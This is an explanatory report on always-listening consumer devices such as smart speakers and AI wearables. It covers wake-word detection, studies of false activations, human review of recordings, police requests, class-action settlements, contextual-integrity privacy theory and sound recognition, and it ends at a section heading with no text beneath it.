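# Always-listening consumer devices: what they can hear and how they should behave

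## How listening devices work and whom they hear

An always-listening device is a consumer product whose microphone stays on while it waits for something to act on, such as a phrase, a siren or a conversation. Smart speakers brought the design into homes in the 2010s, and watches, phones, glasses, wristbands and pendants now take it outside the home. All of these devices pick up ambient audio, the sound around them, including speech not directed at them. They differ in how much of that sound they turn into information, how long that information is kept and who can access it.

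The Bee Eclipse, which Amazon launched in October 2026, is a card-sized listening device that sits on the back of a phone. Suppose its owner switches it on and leaves the phone on a café table. A friend sitting opposite him says that she will leave her job in the spring and has not told her employer. At the next table, a couple of meters away, two strangers discuss a biopsy result while the espresso machine hisses. The microphone picks up all of this at once, and the only physical difference between the friend's voice and the strangers' voices is that hers is a little louder.

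### From microphone to answer

The microphone turns air pressure into a stream of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. At this stage the stream still contains the words, the sounds of the room, and the vocal features that could identify or characterize each speaker, together called a voiceprint. Any software with access to the microphone could obtain all of this, and so could an intruder who has taken over that software.

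The numbers then go into a rolling buffer, a short stretch of memory in which new audio continuously overwrites old audio. The device needs one because a detector can recognize a phrase only after the speaker has finished it, and by then the start has passed. At two bytes per number, 15 seconds of speech take up only 480,000 bytes, less than a typical photograph. On its newest watches, Apple puts the buffer in a sealed compartment of the chip and states that the operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access it. On a device without such a compartment, the buffer's privacy depends on the software.

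A small detector reads the buffer all the time. It has to run on very little power, so it only compares the last moment of sound with a pattern and produces a score. A score above a set threshold starts the rest of the system. Amazon says in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that its detector looks for the acoustic pattern of the wake word (the phrase that makes a voice assistant start treating speech as a request), and that its devices neither store audio nor send it to the cloud before that match or the press of a button. Until then, there is little for anyone to take beyond a score and a few seconds of sound about to be deleted. The weak spot is the threshold, because the score sometimes passes it when nobody has said the phrase. Such a false activation passes on speech that nobody meant for the device.

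A person triggers a note-taking device. Bee explains that the owner of its previous model, the Pioneer, pressed a button to stop capture, and that if the owner forgot, the device stopped by default after 15 minutes of silence. A café may not be silent for that long all afternoon. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* noted that it is unclear whether capture ends while other people near the owner keep talking.

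Once the device is triggered, a larger model turns sound into words, and the strangers' conversation about a biopsy can become text. The model may run on the user's own hardware, without sending the audio to a server (on-device processing), or in a data center. If it runs on a server, the company operating the server handles the speech, and its contractors may too.

Companies differ widely in what they store after a device processes speech. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which covers its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, says that Meta stores recordings and transcripts of voice interactions by default, for up to a year, to improve its products. Trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings, with the pitch of the voices changed. The recordings include any background sound during the request, so a reviewer may hear a bystander because someone nearby asked the glasses to play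 the next song. A bystander is a person whose speech or sounds a device captures though they neither own it nor are addressing it. Bee's product page, *Your personal wearable AI*, promises that Bee processes audio instantly and then discards it, and that it encrypts conversations with keys only the user controls, so that even Amazon cannot read them unless the user chooses to share them.

Deleting audio destroys the recorded voices, which is a real protection, but it does much less to protect what was said. An hour of speech takes up about 115 megabytes as audio. At an ordinary speaking rate, the same hour is some 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes of text, about two thousand times less. Text is also easier to search, copy and forward. A surviving transcript or good summary would still contain the friend's plan to resign, and the owner, anyone who can unlock his phone, and possibly a court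 could obtain it. Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* reports that lawyers have long warned about automated recording tools because an offhand comment can turn up in someone's lawsuit.

In the last stage, the device answers or acts. Everyone within earshot can hear a spoken answer, but an action can reach people further away. *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Bee connects to Gmail, Google Calendar and Microsoft Outlook, and can help draft emails and set up events from past discussions. If the owner lets it add "lunch before she leaves in April" to a calendar he shares with colleagues, they can read it too. He can also connect Bee to Amazon.com, which then suggests products based on what came up in conversation. The friend has no say in whether he does either.

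### Four functions, and what is on sale

The same microphone can serve four quite different purposes, and the purpose sets a floor under how much the device must process.

**Waiting for a wake word**, as Amazon's Echo speakers do, needs the least audio. The detector can discard nearly everything, and a perfect one would pass on only requests. But Meta's glasses also accept some commands without a wake word, such as "pause music" while music is playing.

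**Sound recognition** assigns labels such as "siren" or "dishwashing" to non-speech audio. The Apple Watch Series 12, announced in September 2026, detects sirens, alarms and doorbells and notifies the wearer, which is especially useful to people who are deaf or hard of hearing. The analysis runs on the watch and iPhone. The microphone also picks up nearby conversations, but the system need not keep any record of them because it only has to output a label.

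**Transcribing or summarizing speech** uses the conversation itself as its material. Amazon's current products of this kind are the $100 Eclipse and the Bee Frontier, a $75 wristband. At their launch, Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, said, "They listen to your whole day" (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices*, 2026). Bee keeps data for 14 days, and longer for users who pay $12 a month. Apple has announced a rival, Siri Recap, for its watch, and still lists it as due in beta later in the year.

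A device may also **answer questions about what it heard**. An owner who has linked a Bee to Alexa+, Amazon's generative voice assistant, can ask "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" Since Bee has already deleted the sound, the answer has to come from text. An audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers questions about it in words, could respond to a question about how a friend sounded as well as what she said.

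The market is changing quickly. Meta began selling the Muse Charm in the United States in early December 2026. News Radio 570 WWNC's *Meta Launches Muse Charm AI Device For $299* (2026) describes a wearable with two cameras and its own 5G connection that works independently after setup. Meta markets it as an agent and notetaker, but that doesn't necessarily mean it listens all day. The maker of the Friend pendant relaunched it in July with a built-in voice, a much higher price and a subscription for memory, according to PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (2026). Google, Samsung and Snap compete with Meta in glasses, and *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* (Loeffler, 2026) surveys their efforts somewhat critically.

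So far, OpenAI's home device is known only through leaks. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of a movable speaker without a screen, which OpenAI planned to unveil in 2026 and release in 2027. It may use cameras, other sensors and personal data to act more proactively. *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (TechSpot, 2026) adds the shape and likely price. A device that offers help before anyone asks must first interpret what is happening in the room, so a wake word no longer separates what it processes from what it ignores.

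### Who is within earshot

Companies mostly describe privacy from the buyer's point of view. Amazon, for example, says that users decide when to turn the Bee on and can delete what it has gathered. According to Dotson, privacy advocates reply that a buyer's control does not necessarily extend to bystanders. How far it extends depends on who the bystander is.

| Person | What they usually know | What they control |
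|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chose the device and saw its settings, but may not notice an accidental recording | The switch, the settings, deletion and sharing |
| Household member | Knows the device is there, but may never have seen its settings | Can mute a shared speaker or complain; often has no access to the account |
| Child | May know that it answers questions, without grasping what a lasting record means | Only what a parent allows |
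| Guest | Whatever the owner mentions or an indicator light reveals | Can object, change the subject or leave |
| Stranger | Usually nothing | Could move away, but has no reason to |

Members of the owner's household are easy to overlook. A guest who is near the device for an hour can ask about it, but people who live with it stop noticing it and may have no say over an account in someone else's name. Children are in a worse position still, and age limits give them only partial protection. Apple bars people under 18 from turning on Siri Recap, but a parent's watch can still pick up a child's voice.

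The café friend also differs from the strangers in that the owner is taking part in a conversation with her. In most US states, one participant's consent is enough to record a conversation, though Tech Brew counts 11 states that require everyone's. It is hard to see how the owner's consent could cover a discussion at another table. He can't rely on custom to settle the question either. Tech Brew, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a growing number of people who record every meeting, happy hour and first date, many of them apparently without asking.

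### Contextual integrity

If privacy meant secrecy, the strangers would have given it up by choosing to talk in a public place within earshot of others, and they would have no obvious reason to mind a device hearing them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a different account, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and then in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which it arose. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes (such as in confidence, for sale, or under legal compulsion). For example, the flow is proper when a patient tells a doctor about a lump in confidence, but it would be improper if the only change were that the patient's employer received the information instead of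 the doctor.

The strangers' talk in the café reaches the next table on terms everyone there understands. People half-hear their neighbors, pay no attention and forget. If a device adds the biopsy to its owner's notes, the subject and the kind of information stay the same, but the terms change, because a stray sound has become a searchable record. The device may also add recipients. The friend's case is less clear-cut. She meant the owner to know about her job, and people do make notes about their friends, but she probably did not mean the information to reach his calendar, his shopping page or whoever reads either one. Labeling the espresso machine's hiss raises no problem, because the sound contains no one's information.

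An obvious worry about the theory is that it favors whatever people are used to. If enough owners record their lunches, recording lunch becomes the norm and the objection no longer applies. Nissenbaum answers that breaking an existing norm counts against a new practice but doesn't settle the matter, since we must also ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Sometimes it plainly could. A hearing-impaired user quoted on Bee's product page calls the device one of the most helpful tools in daily life. Sellers choose their own testimonials, so this is weak evidence of how well Bee works, but the use it describes is serious. Captions that let a deaf owner follow his friend serve the conversation she came for. They do nothing for the strangers, so the argument for captioning her doesn't justify captioning them.

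### Minimization, disclosure and refusal

A device, or rather the company that designs it, can respect those norms in several ways.

Minimization means collecting, deriving and keeping no more information than the task needs. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bee deletes its audio but collects speech all day. Apple's music recognition limits what it derives and sends. The watch computes a compact signature of the song, from which nobody can reconstruct the sound, and sends only that to the servers of Shazam, Apple's song-identification service. The principle also has some legal force. A Maryland statute limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the product the consumer requested, according to Lynch's *The Next Platform Shift Is Wearable. Is Your Privacy Program Ready?*, an alert from the law firm Dickinson Wright. But how much minimization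 restrains a company depends on how the task is defined. Spotting a siren requires very little information, but if the task is to remember the owner's whole day, a company can call almost anything necessary, and a rule that takes the task as given will restrain very little.

Disclosure means telling people that a device is listening, and what it does with the sound, in time for them to act on it. A green light on the earlier Bee was meant to do this, though BGR noted that it is not immediately visible, especially on a wrist. Even a conspicuous light helps a friend of the owner more than it helps strangers. The friend can ask the owner to switch the device off, while strangers would have to work out what the light means and then interrupt someone they do not know.

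Refusal means declining a request that the device could technically carry out. The owner might ask that evening what the people at the next table were discussing, who the woman was, or whether she sounded ill. He owns the device and pays for the service, and a system built only to satisfy him would answer. Refusing protects the strangers at that point, but it is the easiest of these protections to get around, because the information already exists and the owner can rephrase the question, export the notes or try another program on them. A device that never transcribed the next table would have no record of the biopsy to disclose.

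## Wake words, accidental recordings and what companies did with them

A smart speaker's wake word is supposed to protect private conversations. If no speech leaves the device until someone says "Alexa", a conversation over dinner produces no recording for an employee to hear or a court to demand. This protection depends on the detector, a very small program that has to recognize one phrase all day, often with the television on.

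### How a device recognizes its wake word

The detector first cuts the stream of numbers from the microphone into short, overlapping frames. A typical frame lasts 25 milliseconds and contains 400 numbers, and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds. Speech changes little in so short a time, so each frame captures roughly a single sound.

Next, the software reduces each frame to its acoustic features. It measures the energy of the sound in about 40 frequency bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, much as in human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each measurement, which makes a shouted "Alexa" look more like a murmured one.

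A small neural network converts the features from about the last second of audio, some 4,000 numbers, into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers train it on recordings of many people saying the wake phrase and on far more recordings of other speech, until the phrase scores high and other speech scores low. Because the score measures how closely a sound resembles the phrase, similar-sounding words can also score high, as "a lesson" can for "Alexa".

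The device then compares the score with a threshold. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full control of a first-generation Echo and read its internal scores. A score above 0.57 counted as the wake word. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo registered a near miss but did not turn on its light or upload anything. While it was playing music or in a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then.

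Any threshold will misclassify some sounds. People's requests score low when they mumble or call out from the next room, while some unrelated phrases score high. Lowering the threshold lets through more requests but also more unrelated phrases. Only a better detector can reduce both missed requests and false activations at once.

As a hypothetical example of the tradeoff between missed requests and false activations, suppose a household makes ten requests a day and its speaker checks for the wake word 80,000 times a day. At a high threshold, the speaker misses 5% of requests and wrongly detects the wake word in one check per million. The family has to repeat a request every other day, and the speaker activates by mistake about every 12 days. At a lower threshold, the speaker misses 2% of requests and wrongly detects the wake word in five checks per million. The family then repeats a request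 only every fifth day, but the speaker activates by mistake every two or three days.

Most buyers would probably prefer the lower threshold, because they notice when a speaker ignores them but may never notice a brief recording. A guest who never uses the speaker gets nothing in return for the extra recordings. In April 2020, Google began letting owners adjust the sensitivity themselves, but their guests don't get that choice.

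Manufacturers add a second check by a larger model to catch mistakes without missing more requests. On a phone, this model can run on the main processor, which sleeps until the small detector wakes it. Schönherr and colleagues found that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all ran the check for smart speakers on their servers.

Where the check happens matters for privacy, because a server can check only audio it has received. When Amazon's server rejected a false activation, the Echo stopped sending within a second or two. By then it had uploaded at least a second or two of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the server also accepted the false wake word, the upload could easily last 10 seconds or more.

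Small error rates add up across many devices. A hypothetical fleet of 10 million speakers, each with one false activation a week, would produce about 1.43 million false activations a day. If a second check rejected 90% of these, the assistant would still treat about 143,000 a day as requests. The rejected clips would never leave people's homes if the check ran on the speaker, but the company would receive them too if it ran on a server. At a second and a half each, those 1.29 million rejected clips would total more than 500 hours of audio a day.

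The assumption of 90% may be too high. Schönherr and colleagues found that about half of the sounds that wrongly activated a speaker also got past the company's server, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's server let through only 8 of 197.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes a further check after speech recognition, when the system can analyze words as well as sounds. This could detect that a conversation only began with something that sounded like "Alexa", but the system would have to transcribe some of the conversation first.

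Many assistants also let people continue without repeating the wake word. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a system in which the wake word starts the first exchange, and a classifier then predicts whether later speech is a follow-up or people talking to each other again. A family's privacy just after an answer therefore depends on whether the classifier is right.

### How often speakers got it wrong

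Two research groups measured false activations in 2019 and 2020. Their results are dated because manufacturers have long since replaced the speakers and software tested, but they remain the most careful public measurements of how wake-word detectors fail.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) used television in place of conversation, because shows contain many voices and researchers can use the captions to identify the words before each activation. The team put seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of 12 shows, including *Gilmore Girls* and *The West Wing*, at about the volume of casual conversation. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the speakers' lights and compared the footage with network traffic and, where available, the companies' own logs.

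At worst, a speaker activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour. In the American test, Harman Kardon's Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana, had the most false activations, with 54 different ones in 134 hours of material. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, which is long enough for someone to name a diagnosis or a salary. Most also did not recur reliably when the team replayed the same passage, so people living with a speaker would struggle to learn which words to avoid.

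The indicator lights were fairly reliable. For Amazon and Google speakers, the camera footage and the company's log matched for at least 96% of false activations. In four cases a speaker lit up but the log had no entry, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. This is decent evidence against widespread secret recording by these devices, but people who aren't looking at the speaker won't see the light.

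Schönherr and colleagues searched more deliberately for sounds that trigger speakers. They placed 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a meter from a loudspeaker, and fixed a light sensor to each. They then played 24-hour samples of television, news and recorded speech, running each sample twice. They replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm it, and discarded any passage that contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The table gives their results for English wake words over 288 hours of material.

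| Wake word | False triggers found | Roughly one per | A sound that caused one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1.5 hours | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 99 | 3 hours | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 77 | 4 hours | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 57 | 5 hours | a ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | 7 hours | "Eddard", a name in *Game of Thrones* |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 18 hours | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 36 hours | "a city" |

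The team also deliberately created false triggers. They used a pronouncing dictionary to calculate how many sounds they would have to add, remove or replace to turn an ordinary word or phrase into the wake word, giving different sounds different weights. They then had a synthetic voice read out the closest matches, and found false triggers for every smart speaker they tested. A manufacturer could run the same search before selling a speaker and use the results to improve the detector without recording anyone's home.

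The two studies got very different results for Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found it among the worst speakers, with 51 false activations, while Schönherr and colleagues found it the best of the English-language speakers. Their counting rules probably explain part of the gap. Dubois and colleagues included activations that happened only once, as well as those caused by "Siri" without "Hey". Schönherr and colleagues counted only triggers that activated the speaker again when replayed, and found that Apple's were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's. The speakers may also have run different software.

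Neither set of rates applies directly to a home, where people do not talk 24 hours a day. Schönherr and colleagues also played 24 hours of recordings from real dinner parties, which contain more pauses than a television drama. "Alexa" and "Cortana" each had one false trigger, whereas "Cortana" had between 14 and 29 for each of the five television shows.

The best later figures come from a lawsuit over Alexa. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month, slightly less than once a second, and gets about one in a million of those checks wrong. The plaintiffs pointed to evidence of one to three false activations per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch.

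The order also puts false activations at about 1% of recordings. This is compatible with the one-in-a-million figure because the detector rejects nearly all sounds, and only those it accepts become recordings.

If each device has one to three false activations a month, 10 million devices would produce between 330,000 and a million a day, somewhat fewer than in the invented example. These numbers come from the parties' pretrial evidence, and nobody outside the case has repeated the measurement under controlled conditions. Individual homes can also differ a lot from the average. Judge Robert Lasnik remarked that a home could have false activations every day if someone in it is named Alexa or drives a Lexus. Amazon had called false activations "exceedingly rare" internally, but decided against telling the public that they were "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one.

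### The Portland message

In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that their Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned to tell them to unplug their devices, and was able to say that they had been discussing hardwood floors.

Amazon confirmed the incident and blamed a chain of errors. The Echo had activated on a word that sounded like "Alexa", then mistook the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched the next words it picked up to a name in the family's contacts. It then asked for confirmation and mistook further conversation for "right".

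Amazon called this sequence unlikely, which it was, but the errors were not independent. After the software asked for a name, it matched what it heard to the closest entry in a short list, and after it asked for a yes or no, it accepted almost any sound of agreement. These questions were the only safeguard, and they failed because nobody was listening for them. The wife said she had heard nothing to suggest that the device was about to send a message.

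This recording reached someone the family knew, rather than sitting unheard on a server, so the episode is a plain breach of contextual integrity. The subject and the words stayed the same, but the recipient changed from a spouse to an employee. Nobody can take back a message that someone has heard, so an assistant should need stronger evidence of a request to send speech to another person than of a request to play a song, and should decline without it. Asking for a confirming tap on a phone would have prevented this message from being sent.

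### The people who listened

In 2019, news reports revealed that people listened to some voice assistant recordings, which many owners had assumed only software processed. In April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world, some through contractors, to listen to, transcribe and label Alexa recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor. It counted 153 that the software should never have made, because nobody had clearly said the wake word. Later that month, a contractor told The Guardian that reviewers of Siri recordings regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

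The companies confirmed that people reviewed recordings but stressed that the share was small. Google put it at about 0.2% of audio clips, and Apple at less than 1% of daily Siri activations. When an assistant handles a vast number of requests, even a small percentage can be many recordings. The percentages also don't measure how sensitive the clips were. People usually choose their words when they address a speaker, but a false activation can record them at any moment.

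A company can't tell how often its software misunderstands people unless somebody checks the recordings. Recordings of false activations, which people didn't mean to send, are also the best material for teaching a detector to ignore phrases that sound like its wake word, such as "a lesson". This is a good argument for asking volunteers to share their recordings, but a much weaker one for using everybody's without making it clear that strangers may listen.

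The companies' main failure was poor disclosure, since a person who knows that software will process a request has not necessarily accepted that a contractor will hear it. After the reports, Apple and Google paused their programs, and Amazon added a way to opt out. Apple apologized that August and said it would ask users to opt in and let only its own employees listen. Asking owners to opt in does less to protect their guests, whose voices can still end up in recordings the owner agreed to share.

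### Keeping, deleting and sending less

In May 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to let parents delete their children's data and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and even then it sometimes deleted only the audio and kept the written transcript.

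Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete. It denied breaking the law and settled before trial, so the allegations remain unproven, but the settlement's court order is binding.

The allegation about transcripts matters for adults too, because deleting only the audio leaves a written record of what was said, as it does with Bee. Deleting a child's questions should not depend on a parent finding the right setting.

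For a few years, some Echo owners in the United States could use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The Echo then converted each request to text on the device and sent only the text to Amazon. The setting worked on only three models and only in English. In March 2025, Amazon told its users that it would remove the setting on March 28 because Alexa's new generative features relied on the processing power of Amazon's servers.

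Amazon moved these customers to a setting that sends their audio to its servers and deletes it after processing. Unlike the old setting, this one limits only what Amazon keeps, not what it collects. Amazon's explanation is plausible for the new features, since the large models behind them would not fit on an old Echo Dot. It is harder to see why setting a kitchen timer should require sending a recording to Amazon.

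People also have to trust the company to delete recordings from its servers, whereas anyone with the right equipment can check whether a speaker sends audio, as Dubois and colleagues did. Deletion is an even weaker safeguard after a false activation, because the audio reaches Amazon before anyone knows there is something to delete.

### When the police ask

Investigators can ask a company for any data it keeps. The first well-known request followed the death of Victor Collins, who was found in a hot tub in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015. Prosecutors charged the owner of the house, James Bates, with murder and sought recordings from his Echo. Amazon resisted, arguing that the First Amendment protects what people ask an assistant and what it answers, and that the state had to show a strong need for the recordings. No court ruled on that argument, because Bates agreed in March 2017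 to let Amazon hand over the recordings. Prosecutors dropped the charge that November.

In 2018, a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to turn over two days of recordings from an Echo in a Farmington house where two women had been stabbed to death. The judge found probable cause to believe the device might hold evidence of the attack or its aftermath. In 2019, police in Hallandale Beach, Florida, obtained Echo recordings while investigating how a woman died from a spear wound during an argument.

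In such cases, investigators are partly hoping for a false activation, because a speaker that works as advertised would have no recording of a killing unless someone happened to speak to it at the time. Ordinary requests can also be useful, since a timestamped recording shows that someone was at home and awake.

Not every such request is an abuse. A judge's review of a specific request in a murder case is a serious safeguard, and a recording can clear a suspect as well as convict one. But a court order for two days of audio from a home also covers visitors, most of whom will have had nothing to do with the crime. These cases are the clearest argument for minimization, because a company's promise not to share recordings doesn't bind a court, and a company can't hand over audio it never received.

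### The class actions

American users sued Amazon, Apple and Google over false activations. None of the lawsuits has led to a finding after trial that a company broke the law. Apple and Google settled and deny wrongdoing. The case against Amazon has gone furthest in testing the legal arguments.

The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. Apple* sued in 2019, alleging that Siri recorded private conversations when no one had said "Hey, Siri" or pressed a button. Courthouse News Service's *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025) reports that they also alleged users did not know that people listened to them. IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments* adds the allegation that the recordings may have been used for targeted advertising. The settlement did not establish this last claim, which is the most alarming of them.

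Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over unintended Siri activations. The final approval order, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), covers owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private speech Apple obtained through such an activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, according to Fortune (2025). The settlement is about 6% of that estimate, though the lawyers had an incentive to estimate high.

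iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* reports that payments began in January 2026, at about $8.02 per device for up to five devices. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*.

**Google Assistant.** In a case against Google that also dates from 2019, the plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people without a wake word, and that Google used the recordings to improve its speech recognition and passed some of them to contractors without permission. The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) told users that Google denied all of this and that the court had not decided who was right.

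Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave final approval to the $68 million settlement on October 13, 2026. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claim as users or household members can expect about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million, plus costs. As of mid-October, the court still had to enter a formal judgment before anyone could be paid.

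Buying a device earns more than having it record you because of how the case went. The judge had earlier let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but had refused to let users with accidental recordings do the same. Buyers can prove a purchase with a receipt, while people whose speech a device recorded by mistake often have no way to prove it, or even to know it happened.

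The settlement covers the owner and people who share the owner's home, but not a dinner guest who has no Google Assistant device, even if the speaker recorded the guest. The guest can still sue separately, but is unlikely to know about the recording.

**Alexa.** In *Garner v. Amazon*, which began in 2021, the court has treated device owners' claims differently from those of the people they live with. In May 2022, Judge Lasnik dismissed the wiretapping claims of people who had registered an Alexa device because they had consented to recording, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). They could still argue that Amazon had misled them. In July 2025, he allowed them to pursue that claim as a nationwide class under Washington's consumer protection law, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) by the plaintiffs' law firm, Labaton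 Keller Sucharow. Amazon asked an appeals court to review that decision.

On March 31, 2026, the judge also dismissed the named plaintiffs' consumer protection claim. He found that Amazon had disclosed that false activations happen and had no duty to say how often. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people about deletion and, for some period, about keeping accidental recordings. But none of the named plaintiffs had tried to delete a recording, and they offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. Amazon also produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed their accidental recordings.

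The ruling therefore did not clear Amazon's deletion practices. But it does expose a weakness in using lawsuits like this one to police disclosure, because few people read privacy terms, and those who don't will find it hard to show that the terms deceived them.

The people who had not registered a device were more successful than those who had, and three of them may pursue wiretapping claims over false activations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected Amazon's argument that an owner who accepts its terms binds everyone else who uses the speaker. One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, lived with an Alexa device that her husband had set up. She knew it responded to its wake word and had created a voice profile, but the judge held that this did not prove she knew it might record conversations not meant for it.

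But he also held that she had consented to any recordings made after she sued, because by then she knew about false activations and kept living with the device. It is hard to see that as a real choice. By this logic, someone who objects in court but can't persuade the rest of the household to remove the speaker has agreed to be recorded. Disclosure only helps people who can act on it, and a household member may not be free to unplug the speaker, let alone move out.

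If the remaining wiretapping claims went to trial, the court would have to decide whether Amazon intercepts speech intentionally when it sells a device knowing that about one in a hundred recordings will be made by mistake.

A separate case in Illinois concerns the voiceprints that Amazon creates for Alexa's Voice ID feature, which tells members of a household apart. According to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents, and the parties had scheduled mediation for October 29, 2026. The plaintiffs object to Amazon deriving voiceprints from their voices, which it could do even if the wake-word detector never made a mistake.

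## Recognizing sounds and acting on alarms

The kind of software that detects a wake word can also be trained to recognize a smoke alarm, a cough or a breaking window. Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* explains that Echo speakers recognize alarms with the same technology that recognizes "Alexa". A list of sounds and times can describe a household in some detail even if it includes no words, so sound detection can be more intrusive than it looks. When a device acts on what it recognizes, its mistakes also waste other people's time and sometimes put them in danger.

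### From breaking glass to a notification

Suppose a kitchen window breaks while nobody is home. The microphone records the sound as a stream of numbers called a waveform, in which the break appears as a sudden spike followed by smaller, irregular ones as the pieces land. A slammed door also begins with a spike, so it is hard to tell what happened from the waveform alone.

The software therefore converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a picture of energy by frequency and time. It measures the energy in separate frequency bands over short frames, as a wake-word detector does, and lays the frames side by side. The crack of the window has energy at nearly every frequency, so it forms a bright vertical stripe. The ringing fragments then leave scattered short marks at high frequencies. A slammed door also makes a stripe, but most of its energy is at low frequencies.

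A neural network condenses this picture into an embedding, a list of numbers summarizing the clip. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) describes an office system in which each second of sound becomes a picture of 64 bands by 100 frames, and the network reduces those 6,400 numbers to 32. None of the 32 has an obvious meaning on its own, but training gives similar sounds, such as two windows breaking, similar lists.

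The last part of the network turns the embedding into class scores, one for each label. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because a dog can bark while glass breaks. Our audio window might score 0.88 for "glass breaking", 0.35 for "cutlery and dishes" and 0.01 for "dog". If the threshold for "glass breaking" is 0.8, the device sends a notification to the owner's phone.

When a sound repeats, as a smoke alarm's beep does, the device can wait for several beeps before notifying anyone. A window breaks only once, so the device has to decide from a single sound. Even if it correctly labels that sound "glass breaking", the label doesn't show whether the cause was a burglar, a football or a dropped jar.

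### Fixed lists and free descriptions

Many sound recognizers learn their labels from AudioSet, a dataset Google released in 2017. *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations* (2025) describes it as 2,084,320 ten-second clips from YouTube, with a hierarchy of 632 sound classes. According to *FSD50K* (2020), people labeled the clips with 527 of these classes, and for about 18% of those 527, an estimated half or more of the labels are wrong. The dataset also has many clips of music and speech but few of rarer sounds such as toothbrushes.

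A recognizer with a fixed list of sounds can report only those sounds, so a device without "coughing" on its list does not log coughs. This limit is annoying for someone whose doorbell plays an unusual tune, but it also protects privacy, and outsiders can inspect it.

Newer models accept a written description instead. Engineers train one network on sound and another on text, using clips paired with captions. They adjust both until a clip's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To search for breaking glass, the system embeds the words "glass breaking" and compares the result with each new clip. For a sound embedding *a* and a text embedding *t*, the usual comparison is cosine similarity:

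*s* = (*a* · *t*) / (|*a*| |*t*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

*FlexSED* (2025) presents a detector that also finds when a sound occurred. It first processes the audio without the text prompts, then combines the result with each prompt to produce probabilities. The detector in *Detect Any Sound* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2025) accepts either text or a recording as the query, which would suit the owner of the unusual doorbell.

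The same flexibility removes the privacy limit, because an owner could type "a woman crying" or "two people in the bedroom" without anyone at the company having decided that the product should detect either. The first stage computes its embeddings without using the prompt, so a device that stored them could search last month's sounds for something nobody was looking for at the time. A company that wants to keep the old limit has to restrict the prompts and discard the embeddings quickly.

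### Precision, recall and F1

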